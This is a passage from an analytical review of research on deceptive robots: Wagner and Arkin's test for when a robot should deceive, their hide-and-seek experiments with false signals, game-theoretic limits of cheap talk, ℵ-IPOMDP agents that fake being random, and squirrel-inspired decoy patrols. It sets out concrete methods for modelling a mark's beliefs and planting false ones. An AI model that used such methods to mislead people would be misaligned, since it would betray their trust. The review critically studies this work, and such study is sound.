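Without a trail the robot averages 0, so laying one is worthwhile only if *q* is greater than (1 + *c*)/2. If laying the trail takes half a point off its score, the trail has to fool the seeker more than 75% of the time. The robot returns "true" for this game whatever *q* and *c* are. This is consistent with Wagner and Arkin's description of the conditions as insufficient, but a robot relying on them alone could waste effort on lies that nobody would believe.

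### Knowing what the mark wants

Correspondence depends on both the robot's payoffs and the mark's, but the robot cannot observe the mark's payoffs directly. Wagner and Arkin answered this objection by pointing to the algorithm for building partner models in Wagner's *Creating and Using Matrix Representations of Social Interaction* (2009). The robot identifies its partner by features such as height, hair colour and the tools the partner is carrying, then retrieves the stored model that shares the most features. At first, the only stored model is a copy of the robot's model of itself, so the robot begins by assuming that a stranger has the same actions and preferences as it does. Before each encounter, it predicts what the partner will do and what payoff each of them will get, and afterwards it corrects whatever it got wrong.

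To make these corrections, the robot has to find out what the partner did and how much the partner gained. In the simulations, the robot asked, and a human partner following a script answered. An enemy soldier looking for a hidden robot is unlikely to answer such questions. Wagner acknowledged that the algorithm needs abilities that are hard to build, and suggested starting where people readily report their outcomes, such as physical therapy, where a robot can ask a patient whether an exercise hurts.

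The algorithm was also least accurate in the kind of situation where the deception test matters most, when the partner's payoffs depend on the robot's actions. After 20 encounters, the robot's model of its partner's payoffs was only 63% or 64% accurate in these situations, but it matched the true payoffs when they did not depend on the robot's actions. Wagner attributed the lower accuracy to how the robot handles a partner's action that is missing from its model. The robot records the payoff it observes and provisionally assumes that the partner would have got the same payoff whatever the robot had done.

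In hide-and-seek, that assumption could completely mask the conflict between the robot and the seeker. Suppose the seeker searches the left corridor and finds the robot, and on another occasion searches the right corridor and misses it. If both searches are new to the robot, it records a payoff of 1 for searching left and −1 for searching right, regardless of where it was hiding. The seeker then appears to prefer the left corridor wherever the robot hides. All the variation in the seeker's recorded payoffs comes from its own control, so every product in the correspondence formula is 0, and correspondence is 0 instead of −1. Until further encounters corrected the entries, the robot would not classify the situation as one that warrants deception.

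Learning is even harder when the mark is unpredictable. Wagner expected the algorithm to have limited success with people who vary their actions at random. People sometimes do this in competitive games, and both players should do it in the two-corridor game.

Wagner (2008), in *A Representation for Interaction*, partly addressed worries about inaccurate payoffs by introducing errors into outcome matrices to see how often a robot would then choose the wrong action. He ran 90 simulations for each kind of error, covering every combination of five environments, three roles for the robot and six types of human partner. When he replaced some payoffs with random values, the proportion of wrong choices rose more slowly than the proportion of replaced payoffs. Errors that left the payoffs in the same order, such as adding 10 to all of them, made no difference.

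This is reassuring for a robot that only wants to find its own best action. The deception test is more delicate, because it needs the sizes of the two agents' payoffs on a common scale. Take the two-corridor game again, but suppose that the seeker gets 6 for finding the hider and −6 for missing it, while the hider's payoffs are still 1 and −1. The order of each agent's payoffs is the same as before, and the two still want opposite things. The hider's joint control is −2 and the seeker's is now 12, so

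correspondence = 2(−2 × 12) / (2² + 12²) = −48 / 148 = −0.32.

That is just above the threshold, so the robot returns "false". If the seeker values finding the robot six times as much as the robot values staying hidden, this measure shows less conflict between them. The same thing happens if the robot overestimates the seeker's stakes by a factor of six. Outcome values have no natural unit, so it is not obvious how a robot would discover this mistake.

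None of the deception experiments tested the whole procedure, from learning about a mark to deciding whether to deceive it. Wagner and Arkin generated the payoffs at random in the simulation and wrote them into the robot's model of the seeker in the later hide-and-seek experiments.

### The cost of being found out

The test treats every encounter as though the two agents would never meet again. Wagner and Arkin limited their hide-and-seek experiments to single encounters, and neither robot updated its model of the other from experience. They argued that the experiment would otherwise have become a contest between learning algorithms. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of one false signal, but it excludes the most familiar reason for honesty, which is that people stop believing those who have lied to them.

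The examples above suggest how much a robot could lose this way. Suppose two robots play hide-and-seek once as a training exercise, then work together on rescues in the same building. In the exercise, a false trail that the seeker follows 80% of the time earns the hider 0.6 more than no trail. In each rescue, an honest trail that the partner follows 80% of the time also earns 0.6 more than no trail. If the partner discovers the trick and ignores all later trails, the first rescue cancels the hider's gain and each later rescue adds a loss of 0.6. Even if the chance of discovery is only one in five, the expected loss equals the gain after five rescues. The robot would still return "true" for the exercise because it considers only that game's payoffs.

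To account for lost trust, a designer would have to change the structure of the hide-and-seek matrix as well as its numbers. The matrix's columns list the places where the robot can hide but not the act of laying a false trail, so the designer has no cell from which to subtract the damage to the robot's reputation. The matrix would need separate columns for hiding on the right with a false trail and hiding there without one, and the robot would need to estimate how often it would meet the same partner again.

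Wagner and Arkin warned about robots that deceive too often, but the algorithm keeps no count of past deceptions and cannot become more cautious as their number grows. Wagner returned to the problem in *Lies and Deception*, where one of the research questions is how a robot's history should influence its decision to lie.

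## The hide-and-seek experiment and how a robot chooses a false signal

When the test returns "true", the robot has a reason to deceive but still has to choose a signal. It might lay tracks, make a noise or leave a source of heat, in any of several places, and the seeker would react differently to each. In the second half of Wagner and Arkin's 2011 model, the robot predicts what the seeker would believe after each possible signal, then sends the one whose predicted effect suits it best. It has to do this before the seeker acts, since tracks are useless once the seeker has picked a corridor.

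### An example with three corridors

Suppose the hide-and-seek game has three corridors instead of two and the robot hides in the left one. The winner gets 10 and the loser gets −10. The hider predicts that the seeker will search the corridor with tracks with a probability of 0.8, and each of the others with a probability of 0.1. A seeker would behave this way if it noticed and followed the tracks 70% of the time and otherwise chose a corridor at random, since 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 0.8.

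If *f* is the probability that the seeker finds the hider, the hider's average payoff is 10(1 − *f*) − 10*f*, or 10 − 20*f*.

| Hider's signal | Seeker searches left | Seeker searches centre | Seeker searches right | Hider's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False trail to the centre | 10% | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| No trail | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.3 |
| True trail to the left | 80% | 10% | 10% | −6 |

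The seeker finds the hider 10% of the time after a false trail, 33% of the time with no trail and 80% of the time after a true one. A false trail to the right would work as well as one to the centre. These differences depend on the prediction that the seeker will notice the tracks and believe them. If the seeker could not see tracks, it would find the hider 33% of the time in every case.

### The true matrix and the induced matrix

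Wagner and Arkin's robot reaches its choice less directly. It first works out what it would like the mark to believe, then looks for a signal that would produce that belief. The true matrix contains the payoffs as they really are, given where the hider has decided to hide. The hider knows this matrix and the seeker does not. The induced matrix contains the payoffs as the seeker would see them after a false signal. The procedure has four steps:

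1. The robot finds the mark's action that would be worst for the robot. If the robot is on the left, this is searching left.
2. It subtracts a fixed amount from the mark's payoff for that action and adds a fixed amount to the mark's payoff for every other action. The result is the matrix that the robot would like to induce.
3. For each signal it could send, it predicts how the mark's beliefs would change and what matrix the mark would then see.
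4. It sends the signal whose predicted matrix is closest to the desired one, and goes to its hiding place.

In the example, the seeker's true payoffs for searching left, centre and right are 10, −10 and −10. Wagner and Arkin set both fixed amounts to 20 in their experiments, which turns these payoffs into −10, 10 and 10. No trail can make the seeker believe exactly these false payoffs, because the centre and right corridors would both have to look like certain wins, and the hider can be in only one of them. A trail to either the centre or the right corridor comes closest.

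The robot therefore needs a way to measure how close two matrices are. Wagner and Arkin first compared them cell by cell, but this gave every cell equal weight, whether or not it affected the mark's choice. In a second version, they averaged the mark's payoffs for each action over all the hider's possible locations and compared the averages, to focus on how attractive each corridor looks to the mark.

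Starting from an ideal belief requires the designer to set two constants, and it can miss factors that a direct comparison would include. In the table above, the hider compares its own average payoffs, so a designer could subtract a penalty for laying a trail or give one hiding place a higher value than another. Wagner and Arkin's final comparison uses only the mark's payoffs. The robot also chooses only among false signals, so it cannot choose to stay silent or leave an honest trail.

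### How the robot predicts what the mark will believe

To predict a signal's effect, the robot needs to know the mark's features, actions and payoffs, as well as how the mark interprets evidence. Wagner and Arkin represented this interpretation with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects and probabilities measure how strongly each cause influences its effects. The variables include the hider's location and the locations of heat, sound and tracks. The arrows run from the hider's location to the evidence, because a robot's position determines where its heat, noise and tracks appear.

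In Wagner and Arkin's worked example, all three kinds of evidence point to the right corridor. The robot predicts that the mark will assign a probability of 0.931 to the hider being there and 0.0345 to each of the other two corridors. These figures fit the assumption that each kind of evidence is three times as likely to appear in a corridor if the hider is there as if it is elsewhere. Three independent pieces of evidence then favour the right corridor by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1 over each alternative, and 27/(27 + 1 + 1) = 0.931. One piece would give 3/5, or 60%, and two would give 9/11, or 82%.

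The robot then weights the mark's payoffs by these probabilities. The expected payoff is about 8.6 for searching right (0.931 × 10 − 0.069 × 10) and about −9.3 for searching left or centre, so the robot predicts that the mark will go right.

A signal cannot change the mark's beliefs if the mark cannot detect it, so the robot also needs to know which sensors the mark has. In simulation, the hider learned only about the seeker's sensors, and in the physical hide-and-seek experiment it learned only what the evidence implies. The experiments left open how a robot might discover for itself which of its actions can deceive.

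### How knowledge of the mark affected success in simulation

Wagner and Arkin used simulated robots to test their thesis that a deceiver does better the more it knows about its mark. A hider chose one of three areas at random, and a seeker searched one of them. There were eight types of seeker, one for every combination of infrared sensor, microphone and camera, including one with no sensors. The hider could leave a false heat source, sound or set of tracks.

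Before hiding, the hider asked the seeker up to three questions about which sensors it had. The seeker always answered truthfully. An enemy would be very unlikely to do this, but the questions stood in for what a more capable robot might learn by looking, such as that the seeker carries a camera.

The deception succeeded 78% of the time when the hider asked no questions and 95% when it asked all three. A seeker searching at random would miss the hider about 67% of the time.

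A short calculation gives almost the same results, assuming that the hider sends one kind of signal and that any seeker able to detect it follows it. A hider that knows nothing about the seeker has an even chance of choosing a detectable signal, so it should succeed 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 83% of the time. A hider that knows which sensors the seeker has can choose a detectable signal unless the seeker has none, which happens in one case in eight. It should succeed 7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 2/3 = 96% of the time. The third question doesn't change the calculated success rate, because after two "no" answers the hider would try the remaining signal anyway.

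The simulation therefore supports the thesis in a narrow sense, by showing that a deceiver does better if it knows what its mark can detect. The simulation did not vary what the mark wants or how readily it trusts what it detects, so it did not test whether knowing these things also helps.

The reported margins of error also seem too small for the number of runs. Wagner and Arkin describe 30 runs for each number of questions and give margins of 3 to 5 percentage points, but 30 runs with a 78% success rate would give a margin of about 15 points at the usual 95% confidence level. The reported margins would fit about 240 runs, so Wagner and Arkin may have done 30 for each of the eight types of seeker.

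Seekers with sensors were easier to fool than the seeker with none, which could not detect the false signals and searched at random. Better sensing was a disadvantage because the false signals were the only things the seekers could detect in the experiment. Outside the simulation, an infrared sensor might also pick up the heat of the hiding robot.

### The experiment with physical robots

For the physical experiment, Wagner and Arkin used the Rovio, a small wheeled robot made by WowWee, as both hider and seeker. It has a webcam on an extendable neck and can drive only on smooth, flat floors. The robot could hide in one of three places, on the left, in the centre or on the right. Blue, red and green markers stood along the routes to them, and the hider typically knocked over one or more on its way. The seeker could infer where the hider had gone from which markers had fallen.

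Each robot first learned what the markers implied by driving to every hiding place ten times and recording which markers fell. The table gives the proportion of trips on which each robot knocked over each marker.

| Destination | Hider: blue | Hider: red | Hider: green | Seeker: blue | Seeker: red | Seeker: green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 80% | 50% | 0% | 70% | 10% | 0% |
| Centre | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 10% |
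| Right | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Suppose the seeker finds the red marker down and the others standing. From experience, it estimates the probability of this pattern as 0.3 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.03 if the hider went left, 1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 if it went to the centre, and 0 if it went right. Starting from equal chances for the three locations, the seeker calculates a 94% probability (0.45/0.48) that the hider is in the centre and a 6% probability that it is on the left.

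Wagner and Arkin present these two figures as the hider's expectation, but they come from the seeker's data. The hider's own data give 85% for the centre, 9% for the left and 6% for the right. Both robots would draw the same conclusion, so the error does not change which signal the hider should send. It does show how the hider's prediction could go wrong, because the hider assumed that the seeker would interpret the markers as it did. That was reasonable for two robots of the same model that had practised on the same course, but a wider robot might have knocked over different markers and learned to interpret the same pattern differently.

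To send a false signal, the hider drove towards a decoy location until it had passed the markers, then turned and went to its real hiding place. For example, to appear to be in the centre, it would knock over the red marker and then head left or right, ideally without touching anything else. The seeker used its camera to see which coloured markers were still standing, calculated the most likely hiding place and searched there.

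The deception succeeded in 15 of 20 trials (75%). The hider produced the wrong pattern of markers in seven trials, including all five failures. In two of the failures, it tried to signal that it was in the centre but missed the red marker and knocked over nothing. In the other three, it accidentally knocked over a marker that gave away its real location. In the remaining two trials with wrong patterns, the deception happened to succeed anyway.

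The seeker went to the wrong place in all 13 trials where the hider produced the signal it intended. The hider's predictions about the seeker were good enough to deceive it every time, and the hider's driving caused all the failures.

The hider's 75% success rate is not clearly better than chance. A seeker that ignored the markers and searched at random would miss the hider two-thirds of the time on average, and would have about a 30% chance of missing it in at least 15 of 20 trials. Another useful comparison is with a hider that drives straight to its hiding place and so leaves honest evidence behind. If the markers fall independently, the table implies that the seeker would find such a hider on 80% of trips to the left, 100% of trips to the centre and 81% of trips to the right, an average of 87%. In the experiment it found the hider 25% of the time. Wagner and Arkin did not run trials with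 an honest hider, so the 87% estimate depends on only ten practice trips to each place, but it suggests that the false signals helped the hider a great deal.

*Acting Deceptively* does not establish that the method would fool a person. The only target in the physical experiment was another Rovio, which always searched where the markers made the hider seem most likely to be. *Researchers give robots the capability for deceptive behavior* (2010), a press release, however, describes algorithms for deciding whether to deceive a human or another machine.

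### A seeker that expects lies

The main weakness of the result is that the seeker trusted the markers. It had learned what they look like after honest trips and could not account for a deceptive hider knocking one over on purpose.

The hider's model of the seeker had the same gap. Its network included a variable for each kind of evidence but none for whether the hider had planted it. Wagner and Arkin defined the location variable in two ways, as the place where the hider is and as the corridor that the seeker will search. These definitions match if the seeker believes the evidence and searches where the hider appears to be, but a suspicious seeker might search somewhere else. As built, the model could represent a seeker that cannot see tracks, but not one that sees tracks and distrusts them.

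In the three-corridor example, suppose the seeker sees tracks and believes they are accurate with probability *t*. False tracks are equally likely to lead to either of the two wrong corridors. The hider is then in the corridor the tracks lead to with probability *t* and in each of the others with probability (1 − *t*)/2. The seeker should follow the tracks if *t* is above one-third and avoid them if it is below.

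A hider that always lies has a *t* of 0. A seeker that knows this can rule out the corridor with tracks and choose between the other two, so it finds the hider half the time. If the hider laid no trail, the seeker would find it only a third of the time. Against a seeker that knows its habits, the hider can do no better than to lay an honest trail one time in three. The trail then carries no information, and the seeker again finds the hider a third of the time.

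If the hider does not know what kind of seeker it faces, its decision depends on how common suspicion is. Let *s* be the proportion of seekers that know the hider always lies, and suppose that the rest respond as in the first table. A false trail leads to discovery with probability

0.1(1 − *s*) + 0.5*s* = 0.1 + 0.4*s*.

This is below one-third as long as *s* is below about 58%, so a false trail can be worth laying even if half of all seekers recognize it as false.

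### Why costless signals carry no information in pure conflict

The same result holds in much more general settings than the three corridors. Economists call a signal cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and does not commit the sender to anything. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) analysed a sender that has private information and a receiver whose action affects them both. In every equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the sender divides the possible values of its information into ranges and in effect reports only which range the true value lies in. For example, a company analyst who privately rates a share at 3 out of 10 might reveal only that it is below 6.

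The closer the two sides' preferences are, the more information the sender can convey in equilibrium. If their preferences are far enough apart, the only equilibrium is "babbling", in which the message is unrelated to the truth and the receiver ignores it.

Crawford (2019) argues in *Deceived while Rational*, a lecture on deception and gullibility, that in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the receiver learns nothing from messages in equilibrium and the sender gains nothing by sending them. If a message did carry information, the receiver could use it to raise its own payoff, which would lower the sender's. The sender would then do better to make the message uninformative.

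This is a difficulty for Wagner and Arkin's model because their test selects situations of strong conflict, where a fully rational mark has the most reason to ignore a signal.

The argument depends on the signal being easy to fake. Tracks that a robot cannot avoid leaving are real evidence, so a seeker is right to follow them if few robots know how to fake them. The Rovio's markers fell between easily faked signals and unavoidable tracks. The hider could easily lie by driving past any marker and then turning away, but in three trials, while trying to deceive, it accidentally knocked over a marker that revealed its location. A seeker could learn from such accidents even if it knew that the hider always intended to deceive.

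### Why people still believe false signals

Enemies can fool people with false signals that take little effort to send. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) begins with the Allied invasion of Normandy in 1944. The Allies placed a fake invasion force in the Thames Estuary, and the Germans put too much of their defence at Calais. In a fully rational equilibrium, the Germans would have disregarded the fake army.

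Crawford explains such cases by assuming that many people reason only a few steps ahead, starting from the literal meaning of a message and then adjusting for what the other side might be doing. In the three-corridor game, the simplest seeker follows the trail. A hider that expects this lays a false trail. A seeker that expects a false trail avoids it, and a hider that expects such a seeker hides at the end of its own trail. The table gives the seeker's chance of finding the hider if the seeker always notices the trail.

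| | Hider lays a false trail | Hider lays a true trail |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeker follows the trail** | 0% | 100% |
| **Seeker avoids the trail** | 50% | 0% |

No choice in this table is best against both kinds of opponent. The 2019 lecture illustrates the double bluff with a scene from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee by an easy main road or the difficult Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming waits on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao takes the fires for a trick, chooses that road and runs into the ambush. Kongming's signal is true, and it works because he predicted that Cao Cao would expect a lie.

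Wagner and Arkin's hider reasons one step further than the simplest seeker. It can never choose Kongming's tactic, since it considers only false signals and its partner model doesn't represent distrust. A more complete partner model would estimate how many steps of reasoning a particular target is likely to take.

Experiments give some reason to expect the targets of deception to be trusting. In one that the lecture describes, by Wang, Spezio and Camerer, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a number to a receiver, who then chose a number. The receiver did best by matching the true number, and the sender did best if the receiver's choice exceeded the true number by 0, 1 or 2, depending on the treatment. With a difference of 2, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information, so the receiver should always choose 3. In practice, senders exaggerated, but their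 messages were still informative, and receivers believed them more than they should have. The correlation between the true number and the receiver's choice fell as the two sides' interests diverged, in line with the 1982 theory.

This evidence makes a trusting seeker more plausible than equilibrium theory suggests, but it does not show that a soldier hunting for a robot would be as trusting, because the experiment's senders and receivers had partly shared interests. Both preferred a higher choice when the true number was higher. Crawford's 2003 model also allows for both fully strategic people and people who reason only a few steps ahead. If strategic players are common enough on both sides, messages do not affect the outcome. A strategic sender chooses the message that fools the most common kind of receiver when strategic players are rare.

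### What deeper models of belief add

Researchers have built agents that explicitly represent this back-and-forth. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) uses a framework in which the simplest agents react to what happens without modelling other agents. Agents one level up infer what kind of simple agent they are facing. Agents at the next level model the beliefs of those agents, and so on. An agent cannot correctly model another that reasons at a higher level, so the higher-level agent can exploit it.

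They demonstrated this with a game in which a sender repeatedly offers a receiver a share of some money. If the receiver refuses an offer, neither gets anything. The receiver believes that the sender either makes offers at random or tries to keep as much as possible. Refusing a greedy sender's low offers is worthwhile because it raises the next offer. Refusing a random sender has no such effect, so the receiver should accept any offer.

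A deeper-reasoning sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It makes one fairly generous offer, which a greedy sender would be very unlikely to make, and then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver keeps accepting them because a random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers. On average, the deceiver kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected. It gave up some money in the first round to create a false belief, much as a hider puts effort into a false trail.

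Alon and colleagues then gave the receiver an alarm. The receiver checks whether the sequence of offers looks typical of the kind of sender it believes it faces, and whether its total earnings fall within the range it expects. If either check fails, the receiver stops relying on its beliefs about the sender, which it can do without understanding the trick. In the money game, it refuses all further offers, which hurts both sides but gives the sender a reason to behave better. In one setting, the alarm reduced the sender's earnings relative to the receiver's by more than 40%.

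In games of pure conflict, the receiver instead switches to the strategy with the best guaranteed result. For a seeker in the three-corridor game, this means ignoring the tracks and searching at random. The seeker will then find the hider a third of the time, whatever the hider does. A seeker can therefore avoid being misled by a false trail without working out how many steps ahead the hider is thinking.

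If the alarm is too strict, the receiver mistakes a genuinely random sender for a deceiver and loses money by refusing its offers. A deceiver that understands the alarm can also stay just below its threshold, although this limits how much the deceiver can take. The alarm needs a history of behaviour to check, so it would not have helped the seeker in Wagner and Arkin's single encounters.

Another approach assumes from the start that everyone may deceive. *A Dynamic Game Framework for Rational and Persistent Robot Deception* (2019) models several robots that have private information and interact over a fixed number of stages. Each robot takes into account that the others are rational and may try to mislead it, and the solution is an equilibrium in which no robot would gain by changing only its own strategy. This approach doesn't rely on a gullible target, but it gives up the advantage of knowing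 a particular target's weaknesses.

Repeated encounters make trust harder to exploit. Suppose a seeker has seen ten honest trails and estimates *t* as the proportion of all trails that were honest. After *n* false trails, its estimate is 10/(10 + *n*), which falls to one-third after 20 false trails. At that point it has no reason to follow the tracks, and after one more false trail it should avoid them. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a more capable observer, a neural network that tries to predict a moving agent's destination and learns the full route and true destination after every trip. In their grid-world simulations, methods designed for a single encounter became much less effective as the observer learned. Adjusting the route after each trip helped, but the agent was always responding to what the observer had already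 learned. Their method worked better because it also trained the agent to anticipate how the observer would change.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a hide-and-seek game, run in simulation and with physical robots, in which the seeker (the mark) builds its own model of the hider (the deceiver). Wagner and Arkin did not study this case. The seeker knows a set of strategies the hider might be following and has to infer the actual one from incomplete observations. One of the researchers steered the hider with a joystick, using only a map and the view from its front camera, while the seeker made its own decisions.

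## Strategies taken from squirrels and birds, 2012

Wagner and Arkin's hider has to predict what its mark will believe before it can choose a false signal. In 2012, Arkin and two colleagues at Georgia Tech tried a simpler approach. They gave robots and simulated agents deceptive strategies taken from animals, triggered by simple conditions. One strategy came from squirrels that mislead thieves about where their food is, and the other from weak birds that join a group attack on a predator.

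### What squirrels do when thieves are near

Eastern grey squirrels bury nuts one at a time across ranges of up to seven acres, so they cannot guard every nut. *Baffling the Bandits* (Newman, 2008) reports estimates that certain squirrels lose as much as a quarter of their stored food to other squirrels. Michael Steele, a biologist at Wilkes University in Pennsylvania, became interested in how squirrels limit these losses when he sent students to dig up seeds they had just watched squirrels bury, and the students could not find some of them. Steele then noticed that a squirrel would sometimes dig a hole and vigorously cover it up again while still holding the nut in its teeth. It might do this several times before burying the nut.

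Steele, Sylvia Halkin and colleagues published a field study of this behaviour in 2008. According to Northern Woodlands' *Sneaky Squirrels*, the study was based on 500 observational trials in Pennsylvania and Connecticut. Squirrels in Pennsylvania made false burials before the real one, while those in Connecticut usually buried the nut first, then moved away and pulled leaves or soil over an empty spot.

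In a University of Exeter doctoral thesis, *Challenges faced by foraging Eastern grey squirrels, Sciurus carolinensis*, Jayne (2014) reported that false burials made up between 13.2% and 22.3% of 255 caching events across two sites and two seasons. Squirrels made them more often when other squirrels were close by and after a person had stolen a nut.

To test whether the trick works, Steele's team had people watch a squirrel bury acorns and then search for them, as a thief would. When the squirrel had made false burials, the searchers found the acorns only one time in ten, and a successful search took more than twice as long as after an ordinary burial. This is good evidence that food is safer when squirrels make false burials, although those squirrels may also have hidden their acorns more carefully in other ways.

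However, people may not search the way squirrels do. In one of Jayne's laboratory experiments, captive squirrels watched another squirrel bury nuts and could later steal them. They were no better at finding these nuts than ones they had not seen buried. If wild thieves are equally bad at remembering what they have watched, a false burial would have to work differently, perhaps by misleading a thief that searches at once or by leaving disturbed soil for a later one to investigate.

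Under Bond and Robinson's definition, false burials are deception if they tend to help the squirrel keep its food, whatever the squirrel intends. The evidence that squirrels intend to deceive is much weaker. In *Catch me if you can* (2024), d'Isa, Parsons and colleagues note that researchers have rarely documented intentional tactical deception outside primates and the crow family. Steele and colleagues thought it was too early to say that the squirrels deceive intentionally.

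Jayne offers two simpler explanations. The first is indecision. In another laboratory experiment, six squirrels abandoned more half-dug holes when another squirrel was watching than when a person was. They also abandoned more after someone had stolen their nuts, whether or not anyone was watching. Jayne suggests they may simply have been unsure where to bury the next nut. The second explanation is that a squirrel with its head in a hole might be swapping the nut in its mouth for one already buried there, in which case the hole is not empty.

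The behaviour also seems to be rare in Britain, where grey squirrels are an introduced species. Jayne visited 97 locations and saw it once, when a squirrel in an Exeter cemetery appeared to bury a nut and then ran up a tree with a nut still in its mouth. No competitor was within 20 metres, although Jayne had played the squirrel a recording of another squirrel's alarm call less than a minute earlier. *Influences on the food-storing behaviour of the grey squirrel*, another Exeter thesis, found that grey squirrels respond flexibly to each other's presence, but that reactions to visible cues could explain the results without any higher cognitive skill.

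### The squirrel robot as a state machine

The squirrels' strategy is easy to program because it is a reaction to a visible cue. In *Biologically-Inspired Deceptive Behavior for a Robot* (2012), Shim and Arkin turned it into a state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and switches between them when certain conditions hold. They proposed it for military robots that protect supplies.

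In Shim and Arkin's account, a squirrel patrols its stores to check on them, but visits several empty sites instead if a competitor is nearby, whereas Newman and Jayne describe false burials, which a squirrel makes while it is hiding food. Shim and Arkin's robot is therefore a loose adaptation of the behaviour, and the squirrels' success does not show that a false patrol would work.

The robot goes through five stages:

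1. **Store.** It wanders until it sees a food item, picks it up, chooses one of several storage sites according to preset probabilities and drops the item there. It repeats this until any one site holds more than a set number of items.
2. **Patrol.** It travels between the real stores, waiting at each for one second per item.
3. **Detect.** It watches for a competitor, which it recognises by colour.
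4. **Mislead.** When it sees one, it starts visiting empty sites, choosing among them with equal probability and waiting at each for a while.
5. **Return.** When it can no longer see the competitor, it goes back to patrolling the real stores.

During an honest patrol, fuller stores get more visits. If the robot is at store *i*, the probability that it goes next to store *j* is

*P* = (items in *j*) / (items in all stores except *i*).

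Shim and Arkin give an example with 10 items in the first store and one in each of the others.

| Robot is now at | Goes to store 1 | Goes to store 2 | Goes to store 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Store 1** (10 items) | – | 50% | 50% |
| **Store 2** (1 item) | 91% | – | 9% |
| **Store 3** (1 item) | 91% | 9% | – |

Over a long patrol, these rules send the robot to the first store, which is the largest, on about 48% of its visits. It also waits there ten times as long as at any other store, so it spends 90% of its waiting time there. Anyone watching the patrol could easily tell where most of the food is.

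The competitor uses this clue. It wanders until it sees the squirrel robot, then times how long the robot stays in one place. If the robot stays longer than a set threshold, the competitor concludes that it has found a store and goes there to steal. Otherwise it goes back to wandering. With a threshold of three seconds, for example, it would recognise the ten-item store but not the other two.

### How long the robot delayed the thief

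Shim and Arkin tested the strategy in MissionLab, their laboratory's robot simulator, with three real stores and three empty sites. They ran the simulation 30 times with the false patrol and 30 times without it, and measured how long the competitor took to find a real store and start stealing. The competitor took an average of 10.4 minutes with the false patrol and 7.69 minutes without it (*p* = 0.0009).

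The robot therefore delayed the theft by an average of 2.7 minutes, or 35%. The spread of the results implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 4.2 minutes. The benefit varied a good deal, and in three of the first ten pairs of runs, whose times Shim and Arkin list, the theft came sooner with deception than without it.

The comparison does not show that false beliefs caused the delay. When the robot starts its false patrol, it also stops visiting the real stores, and the competitor can recognise a store only by seeing the robot wait there. A robot that parked in a corner whenever it saw the competitor would not reveal its stores either. As with the Lausanne robots that turned off their lights at the food, a third condition would be needed to separate the benefit of concealment from that of false signalling. Here, the robot would stay away from its stores without visiting empty sites.

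Under the rules that Shim and Arkin describe, a competitor that found a store despite the robot's deception must have seen the robot waiting at a real store before the robot saw it, or while the robot had lost sight of it. If so, better eyesight for the robot might have protected the food more than better deception.

In *Robot Deception and Squirrel Behavior* (2014), Shim and Arkin reported tests with two Pioneer robots, a wheeled model common in research. Two blue baskets served as the real stores, and three yellow cones marked the empty sites. The researchers left out the storing stage and assumed the food was already in place. In the first test, a person drove the competitor towards the squirrel robot by remote control. The squirrel robot detected the orange ball mounted on the competitor and switched to the empty sites as intended.

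In the second test, the competitor made its own decisions, using an external camera to track where the squirrel robot was and whether it had stayed there for more than three seconds. Shim and Arkin gave the competitor between one and ten minutes to find a real store, and ran five trials at each time limit, with and without deception.

| Time limit | 1 min | 2 min | 3 min | 4 min | Each limit from 5 to 10 min |
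|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thefts with deception (out of 5)** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **Thefts without deception (out of 5)** | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Deception made a difference only at the three- and four-minute limits, where it prevented five thefts in ten trials. With five minutes or more, the competitor always succeeded. Shim and Arkin fitted a curve to each row and concluded that deception slowed the competitor. They printed the two equations under the wrong headings, but their conclusion matches the data. The trials support the simulation's finding of a short delay, although five runs at each limit are too few to measure the delay precisely.

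A Georgia Tech press release described the deceiving robot luring the "predator" to the false locations, but the published results give only the number of successful thefts. They do not include how often the competitor went to an empty site, which would have been the most direct evidence that it had formed a false belief.

### The handicap principle and the cost of bluffing

Visiting an empty site takes the squirrel robot very little effort, and in situations of pure conflict a fully rational mark would ignore a signal that is so easy to send. Some signals in nature place a heavy burden on the sender, and biologists have long argued that this burden can make them believable. The biologists Amotz and Avishag Zahavi developed the handicap principle, which holds that a signal will be honest if the burden of sending it is large enough and falls more heavily on animals that would be lying.

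Suppose that looking strong is worth 5 points to a bird. A strong bird that confronts a predator loses 2 points on average, because it can usually escape, while a weak bird loses 8. Overall, a strong bird gains 3 points by confronting the predator and a weak one loses 3, so only strong birds do it. The predator can then safely treat the behaviour as a sign of strength.

In its original form, the principle left no room for lies. As Arkin, in *Robots that Need to Mislead*, explains, Johnstone and Grafen argued in 1993 that a certain amount of bluffing can persist without destroying the signal's value. To see why, suppose that the predator gains 4 points by attacking a weak bird and loses 6 by attacking a strong one. If a proportion *b* of the birds that look strong are bluffing, an attack on one of them is worth on average

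4*b* − 6(1 − *b*) = 10*b* − 6.

The predator should leave these birds alone as long as fewer than 60% of them are bluffing. A few weak birds can therefore benefit from giving the signal, because strong birds keep it credible.

### When a weak bird should join the mob

Arabian babblers, an early case study for the handicap principle, defend themselves by mobbing, in which a group harasses a predator until it gives up. Davis (2012), in *Mobbing Behavior and Deceit and its role in Bioinspired Autonomous Robotic Agents*, simulated bluffing with a model of the babblers developed with Arkin. In the model, a weak bird that probably could not escape an attack can pretend to be strong by joining the mob. The predator flees if the mob is large enough to frustrate it, but otherwise may attack.

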